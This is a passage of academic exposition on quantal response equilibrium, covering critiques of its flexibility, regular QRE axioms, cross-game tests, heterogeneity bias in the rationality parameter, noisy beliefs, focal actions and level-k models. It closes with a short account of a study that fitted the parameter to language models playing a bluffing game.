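The estimates so far assume that people follow the logit rule and that everyone has the same λ. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. They also doubt that a close fit supports QRE, because QRE with a flexible error distribution can fit almost any data.

### Fitting any behaviour in one game

Suppose player 1 in the coordination game chooses A 20% of the time and player 2 chooses it 90% of the time. A's advantage over B is 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 for player 1 and 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for player 2, so both players usually choose the worse action.

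An analyst can still describe this as a QRE. For example, if player 1's payoff from B contains an error of +2 with probability 0.8 and −8 with probability 0.2, the error averages zero. B looks better whenever the error is +2, so player 1 chooses B exactly 80% of the time. Similarly, an error on A of +0.5 with probability 0.9 and −4.5 with probability 0.1 also averages zero and leads player 2 to choose A 90% of the time. Each player knows the other's true frequencies and chooses the action that looks best, as QRE requires.

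The construction works for any frequencies strictly between zero and one. Suppose a player's worse action pays H less than the better one, and the player chooses it with probability p. The analyst can give the worse action an error of α with probability p and −pα/(1 − p) otherwise, for any α above H. The error averages zero, and the player chooses the worse action exactly when the error is α. Because H depends only on the other players' observed frequencies, the analyst can construct each player's errors separately. Haile and colleagues prove the result for any number of players and actions, and show that smooth error distributions also work.

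Requiring every action's error to have the same distribution does not help if the errors can be correlated. Suppose the better action's error ξ is uniform between −κ and κ, and the worse action's error is ξ + δ, with δ above H, minus 2κ whenever that sum exceeds κ. Both errors are then uniform on the same interval. The worse action looks better unless the subtraction happens, so the player chooses it with probability 1 − δ/(2κ). With δ = 2 and κ = 5, player 1 chooses the worse action 80% of the time.

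This conclusion holds however many times the same game is played. It also means that an analyst who does not know the payoffs cannot learn anything about them from the frequencies in one game without restricting the errors further.

### What the logit form and regular QRE rule out

No logit QRE fits the example above, because both players favour the worse action. The logit form can still be very permissive in small games. If both players of the coordination game choose A with the same frequency, any frequency below 1/3 or above 1/2 fits a logit QRE for some λ. Haile and colleagues give a three-action example from McKelvey and Palfrey's original study. Once λ passes a threshold, players almost never use one of the actions, and varying λ produces essentially any division between the other two in which the equilibrium action gets at least half.

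Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied to an early version of this criticism in 2005 with regular QRE, which restricts the choice probabilities instead of the errors. It has four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
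- Monotonicity: players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often than actions with lower ones.

The logit rule satisfies all four at any positive λ, and so do many other rules. Monotonicity can be tested in a single game, and Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, report a symmetric game in which it fails. The table gives a player's payoffs, how often people chose each action, and how often they expected others to choose it.

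| | Other chooses R | Other chooses B | Other chooses Y | Observed choices | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 88% | 52% |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 | 6% | 23% |

If B is the most common choice, Y pays more on average than R, so monotonicity requires people to choose Y more often than R. But then Y also pays more than B, so Y should be more common than B. This is a contradiction, so B cannot be the most common choice in any regular QRE. B was nevertheless the best response to the average belief, so the assumption that beliefs are correct is the one that failed here.

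Goeree and García-Pola ran 13 games and rejected the choice predictions of QRE in most of them. The belief data contradicted its assumption of correct expectations in all 13. They chose some of the games to test particular predictions, so QRE may do better in other games. They also argue that researchers overstate the success of QRE when they choose the response function after seeing the data and report only the best-fitting prediction. A fair assessment would count all the outcomes that the model could have fitted.

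### Comparisons across games

QRE becomes much easier to test if the error distribution stays the same when payoffs change. With two actions, a player chooses A when the error on B minus the error on A is smaller than A's payoff advantage, so the probability of choosing A cannot fall if that advantage grows.

For example, suppose players in the coordination game choose A 80% of the time, which gives A an advantage of 1.4. The experimenter then raises the payoff for both choosing A from 2 to 3, and players choose A 70% of the time. A's advantage has risen to 4 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.8, yet they choose it less often. QRE cannot produce both results with the same error distribution, whatever that distribution is.

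Haile and colleagues extend this test to more actions. The analyst ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second. For every k, the total probability of the top k actions must not fall. The test computes expected payoffs from observed play, so the analyst doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium.

Errors might grow with the stakes, and the test would then reject QRE for the wrong reason. A safer design changes only the opponent's payoffs, so the player's own payoff table stays the same and their expected payoffs change only through the opponent's behaviour.

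Experimenters can also test for a fixed error distribution by removing actions. Suppose a player chooses A 30% of the time from a set that includes C and D, and 50% of the time if only C or only D is removed. Under any fixed error distribution, the player must then choose A at least 50 + 50 − 30 = 70% of the time when both are removed. The test requires that the opponent's behaviour stay the same when the player's options change. The experimenter can arrange this by making the opponent's payoffs independent of the player's action.

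### Whether costly mistakes are rarer

The logit rule makes the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the payoff it loses, while the models of Kandori, Mailath and Rob and of Young use a fixed mistake rate. *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games* (Mäs and Nax, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks in which 96% of decisions were best responses to the current situation. Deviations that lost more payoff were rarer, as the logit rule predicts. But deviation rates also varied with the payoffs people had received, which suggested trial and error, and differed between individuals.

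Lim and Neary (2016) reached a different conclusion in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*. Groups of twenty people played a coordination game for 200 rounds and saw a summary of the previous round before each choice. Everyone chose a or b and earned their average payoff from playing each of the others. In one treatment, eleven people got 0.57 for matching on a and 0.43 for matching on b, while the other nine got 0.33 for a and 0.67 for b.

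In Lim and Neary's experiment, more than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round. Suppose everyone has been choosing a. A person in the larger group then loses 0.57 by switching to b, and a person in the smaller group loses 0.33, so the logit rule predicts more deviations in the smaller group. More generally, it predicts that deviations become rarer as the payoff of the best response rises and more common as the payoff of the deviation rises, and that the two effects are equally strong. Lim and Neary found that deviations depended on the payoff of the best response but not on the payoff of the deviation. They also found that deviations differed between the groups and declined over time. A logit rule with one constant λ cannot by itself explain either of these two patterns.

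Some of these deviations were deliberate. In exit surveys, people reported choosing an inferior action to signal that they were unhappy with how the group was playing. The logit rule does not account for such forward-looking choices.

The two experiments are hard to compare. Mäs and Nax's participants did not know the network or other people's payoffs, and half of their treatments had only six payoff levels. Lim and Neary had 80 levels, which makes payoff effects easier to detect. But in their game, each additional person who chooses action a raises its payoff and lowers the payoff of action b by fixed amounts. Separating the two effects therefore requires comparing groups, actions or treatments, which may differ in other ways.

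The analysis of both experiments assumes that people respond to the play they have just seen. Friedman and Ward (2019) avoided this assumption in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* by asking participants what they expected. They used a version of matching pennies in which player 1 gets X at (U, L), 20 at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 20 whenever player 1 gets 0, and 0 otherwise. For each of six values of X, participants stated beliefs and chose actions several times, without feedback.

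In every game, both players chose an action more often when their stated beliefs gave it a higher expected payoff, which supports responsiveness. Monotonicity failed for player 1, who at some beliefs chose the worse action more than half the time. At those beliefs, the better action was also more likely to pay nothing. If X were 80, for example, a player who believed L had probability 0.3 would expect 24 from U and 14 from D, but U would pay nothing 70% of the time. Friedman and Ward attribute the failures to utility that rises less than proportionally with payoffs. A logit rule applied to that utility could still be right, but λ would then depend on the utility function the analyst chose.

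The form of the deviations also affects long-run predictions. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues show that adding intentional deviations to the logit rule changes which social norm it selects in the long run.

### Whether λ carries over to other games

A λ estimated in one game is more useful if it predicts play in another. Haile and colleagues note that most studies estimate a new value for each treatment. They report that one error distribution explained how play changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim an amount and the lower claimant gets a bonus. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a common distribution in their 2002 auction study, and Camerer, Ho and Chong reported in 2004 that one distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed.

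In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber documented departures from Nash equilibrium within individual 2x2 games. Friedman and Ward note that QRE can explain these departures only by predicting too strong a response to payoff scale. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also found that one λ did not fit both players, and proposed a separate λ for each.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, find large differences between roles in two versions of matching pennies from a 2001 study by Goeree and Holt. Row gets 4 at (U, R) and (D, L), 8 at (D, R), and either 32 or 4.4 at (U, L), depending on the game. Column gets 8 at (U, R) and (D, L) and 4 otherwise. The table shows the λ that would explain each player's choices, given the other player's observed choice frequencies.

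| Row's payoff at U, L | Observed U, L | λ from Row's choices | λ from Column's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.96, 0.16 | 2.84 | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 0.08, 0.80 | 5.09 | 0.41 |

Column's two λ estimates are similar, but Row's are 6 and 12 times as large. Row's estimates are sensitive to small changes in Column's choices because the expected payoffs of U and D were close. In the game with 32, Row's λ would fall from 2.84 to 1.32 if Column had chosen L 20% of the time instead of 16%. Even so, a common λ fits badly. The maximum-likelihood estimate for both games together is 0.629, which predicts U frequencies of 0.79 and 0.35, compared with the observed 0.96 and 0.08.

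A common λ has done better in other 2x2 games. In 2008, Selten and Chmura compared five equilibrium concepts on twelve such games and ranked QRE fourth, ahead of only Nash equilibrium. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011, corrected some errors, and found that QRE and the other three alternatives to Nash equilibrium fitted about equally well. The dispute therefore gives little reason to reject a common λ or to prefer QRE to the other three.

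Choices in a game can also depend on which other games people have been playing. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games from a narrow or a wide range. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow. Frydman and Nunnari argue that mental resources are limited, so people's judgements are less noisy when there are fewer possibilities to distinguish. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to this noise. On this account, λ depends on both the person and their recent environment.

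### One λ for a mixed population

Even if each person's λ is constant, a single λ fitted to all of them can vary between games. Suppose half the population has λ = 0.5 and half has λ = 2. When everyone faces A in the coordination game, the groups choose A with probabilities 0.731 and 0.982, so the overall frequency is 0.857. The single λ that gives this frequency is log(0.857/0.143)/2, or about 0.89, which is below the population average of 1.25. This estimate depends on the payoff gap between the two actions.

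| Payoff gap | Single λ that fits the mixed population |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.57 |

Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that with two actions, a single λ fitted to the whole population is below the average λ unless everyone has the same λ or the actions have equal payoffs. The logit probability of choosing the better action is concave in λ, so the average of the groups' probabilities is lower than the probability at the average λ. When the payoff gap is small, the curve is nearly straight and the bias disappears. When the gap is large, almost all the mistakes come from the players with the lowest λ, so the estimate approaches that λ.

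The bias remains when players respond to one another in equilibrium. In a large population with these two groups, the frequency p of A satisfies

p = ½L₀.₅(3p − 1) + ½L₂(3p − 1),

where L₀.₅ and L₂ are the logit probabilities for the two values of λ. The solution is p = 0.808, and an analyst who fits an ordinary logit QRE gets λ = 1.01. If the experimenter doubles all payoffs, p rises only to 0.928 and the estimate falls to 0.72. A single λ of 1.01 would have predicted about 0.98. Mixed populations can therefore produce some of the weak response to payoff scale that seems to contradict QRE, although nobody's λ has changed.

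With more than two actions, the bias is common but not certain. Golman simulated 8,013 cases, and the single λ was below the average in 93% of them. Overall, it was about 85% as large as the average.

Data from one game provide little information about how much people differ. In an experiment that Golman reanalyses, 90% of 214 people chose a dominant action that paid 1 more than the alternative. If everyone has the same λ, this frequency gives λ = log 9, or 2.20. But the same frequency could come from two groups of equal size, one with λ just above log 4, or 1.39, and the other with an extremely large λ. The two descriptions predict very different choice frequencies at other payoff gaps.

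Golman cites Nathaniel Wilcox's 2006 finding that ignoring differences between people also biases estimates of a model in which players learn from past payoffs. A mixed population can appear to learn even when nobody does. In the example with two groups, people who face A make a mistake 14% of the time, but the rate is 25% for those who made a mistake last time, because they probably have the lower λ. In a model with one λ, this might look like habit.

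### Models with individual λ values

Repeated choices by the same people make it possible to estimate how λ varies. Let w_g be the share of people with rationality parameter λ_g. If person i makes choices a_i1, a_i2 and so on, that person's contribution to the likelihood is

Σ w_g Π P(a_it | λ_g),

where the sum runs over groups and the product over the person's choices. The product is inside the sum because each person keeps the same λ. If everyone in the example faces A twice, 3.6% of people make two mistakes, compared with 2.1% if everyone had the same mistake rate of 14%. The difference identifies the mix of λ values, which total counts from one game cannot do.

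The analyst also has to decide what players know about one another. Golman's model assumes that everyone knows the population's average behaviour. Brian Rogers, Thomas Palfrey and Colin Camerer proposed a wider family of models in 2009. Players know the true distribution of λ in one version, but may be wrong about other players' ability in another. The extra flexibility improves the fit to data pooled across games, according to Golman, but players with mistaken beliefs are no longer in a QRE.

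### Noisy beliefs

Choices can look noisy even when people make no mistakes in responding to their beliefs. Suppose 80% of earlier choices in the coordination game were A, and each player sees one of them at random and best responds to it. Players then choose A 80% of the time, and a logit QRE with λ = 0.99 fits this exactly. If the experimenter doubles the payoffs, the players' choices stay the same and the estimate of λ halves.

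In Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium, players always best respond, but their beliefs vary randomly around the other players' true choice frequencies. Changing the payoff scale does not change the model's predictions, which is an advantage over QRE. The drawback is that the model rules out actions that no belief could justify, while subjects in many experiments choose such actions.

Friedman and Ward's experiment suggests that noise in actions and noise in beliefs both matter. Player 1's beliefs were slightly too close to an even split, while player 2's were far too extreme. When X was large, player 2 expected player 1 to choose U overwhelmingly, although player 1's choices stayed fairly close to even. When Friedman and Ward predicted choices with each source of noise removed in turn, noise in actions was more important for player 1 and noise in beliefs was more important for player 2. A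 λ fitted under the assumption of correct beliefs would mix the two kinds of noise.

### Focal actions

People may also favour an action for reasons other than its expected payoff. Kovach and Tserenjigmid add a bonus δ to the payoff of focal actions, which attract extra attention or carry little risk of regret. They treat U as Row's focal action in the game with a payoff of 32 at (U, L), and D as Row's focal action in the game with a payoff of 4.4 there. With λ = 0.423 and δ = 5.50 in both games, the predicted frequencies of U are 0.954 and 0.075, close to the observed 0.96 and 0.08. The Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, falls from 89.3 to 73.4 (lower is better).

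Such a bonus brings back the flexibility that Haile and colleagues criticise if the analyst can choose the focal actions after seeing the data. Kovach and Tserenjigmid therefore also give a rule that identifies focal actions from payoffs alone. An action's maximum regret is the most a player could lose by choosing it instead of the best response. An action is focal if its maximum regret is no higher than the average over the player's actions. In the game with 32, Row's maximum regret is 4 for U and 28 for D, so U is focal. In the other game, it is 4 for U and 0.4 for D, so D is focal. The rule selects the required action in both games, but two games are a small test.

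### Limited strategic depth

A player who reasons only a few steps ahead can also resemble a noisy player in equilibrium. In level-k models, level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond to level-0, and level-2 players respond to level-1. If responses in the coordination game follow the logit rule with λ = 1, level-1 players choose A with probability 0.622 and level-2 players with probability 0.704. An analyst who fitted logit QRE to the level-2 players' choices would estimate λ as 0.78.

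Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, compared QRE with several other behavioral models on ten datasets of two-player games. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest, so extra parameters did not automatically help. The best existing model was quantal level-k, which combines logit responses with limited depth of reasoning. It predicted the pooled data substantially better than QRE, and a simpler variant did better still. These results support the logit rule as a description of noisy responses but count against QRE's assumption of equilibrium beliefs, at least when people play a game for the first time.

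A model may predict well even if its parameters mean little. Wright and Leyton-Brown found that the parameter estimates for quantal level-k did not fit their intended economic interpretations. Level-k models can also be as hard to refute as QRE. Goeree and García-Pola give a symmetric 2x2 game in which level-1 players choose A and level-2 players choose B, so some mix of the two types can match any frequency of A. They also rejected level-k predictions in most of their own games.

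### Language models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to games played by AI language models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In their bluffing game, each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have at least that number, and can challenge the other's claim. The estimates for the five models with usable data range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not compare these values with human estimates, because λ depends on payoff units and on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Their fitting formula also uses a fixed rule of thumb instead of the game's actual payoffs. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew earlier estimates of λ for two other models, because those estimates mainly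 described a default move that the software inserted when a model returned an empty answer.
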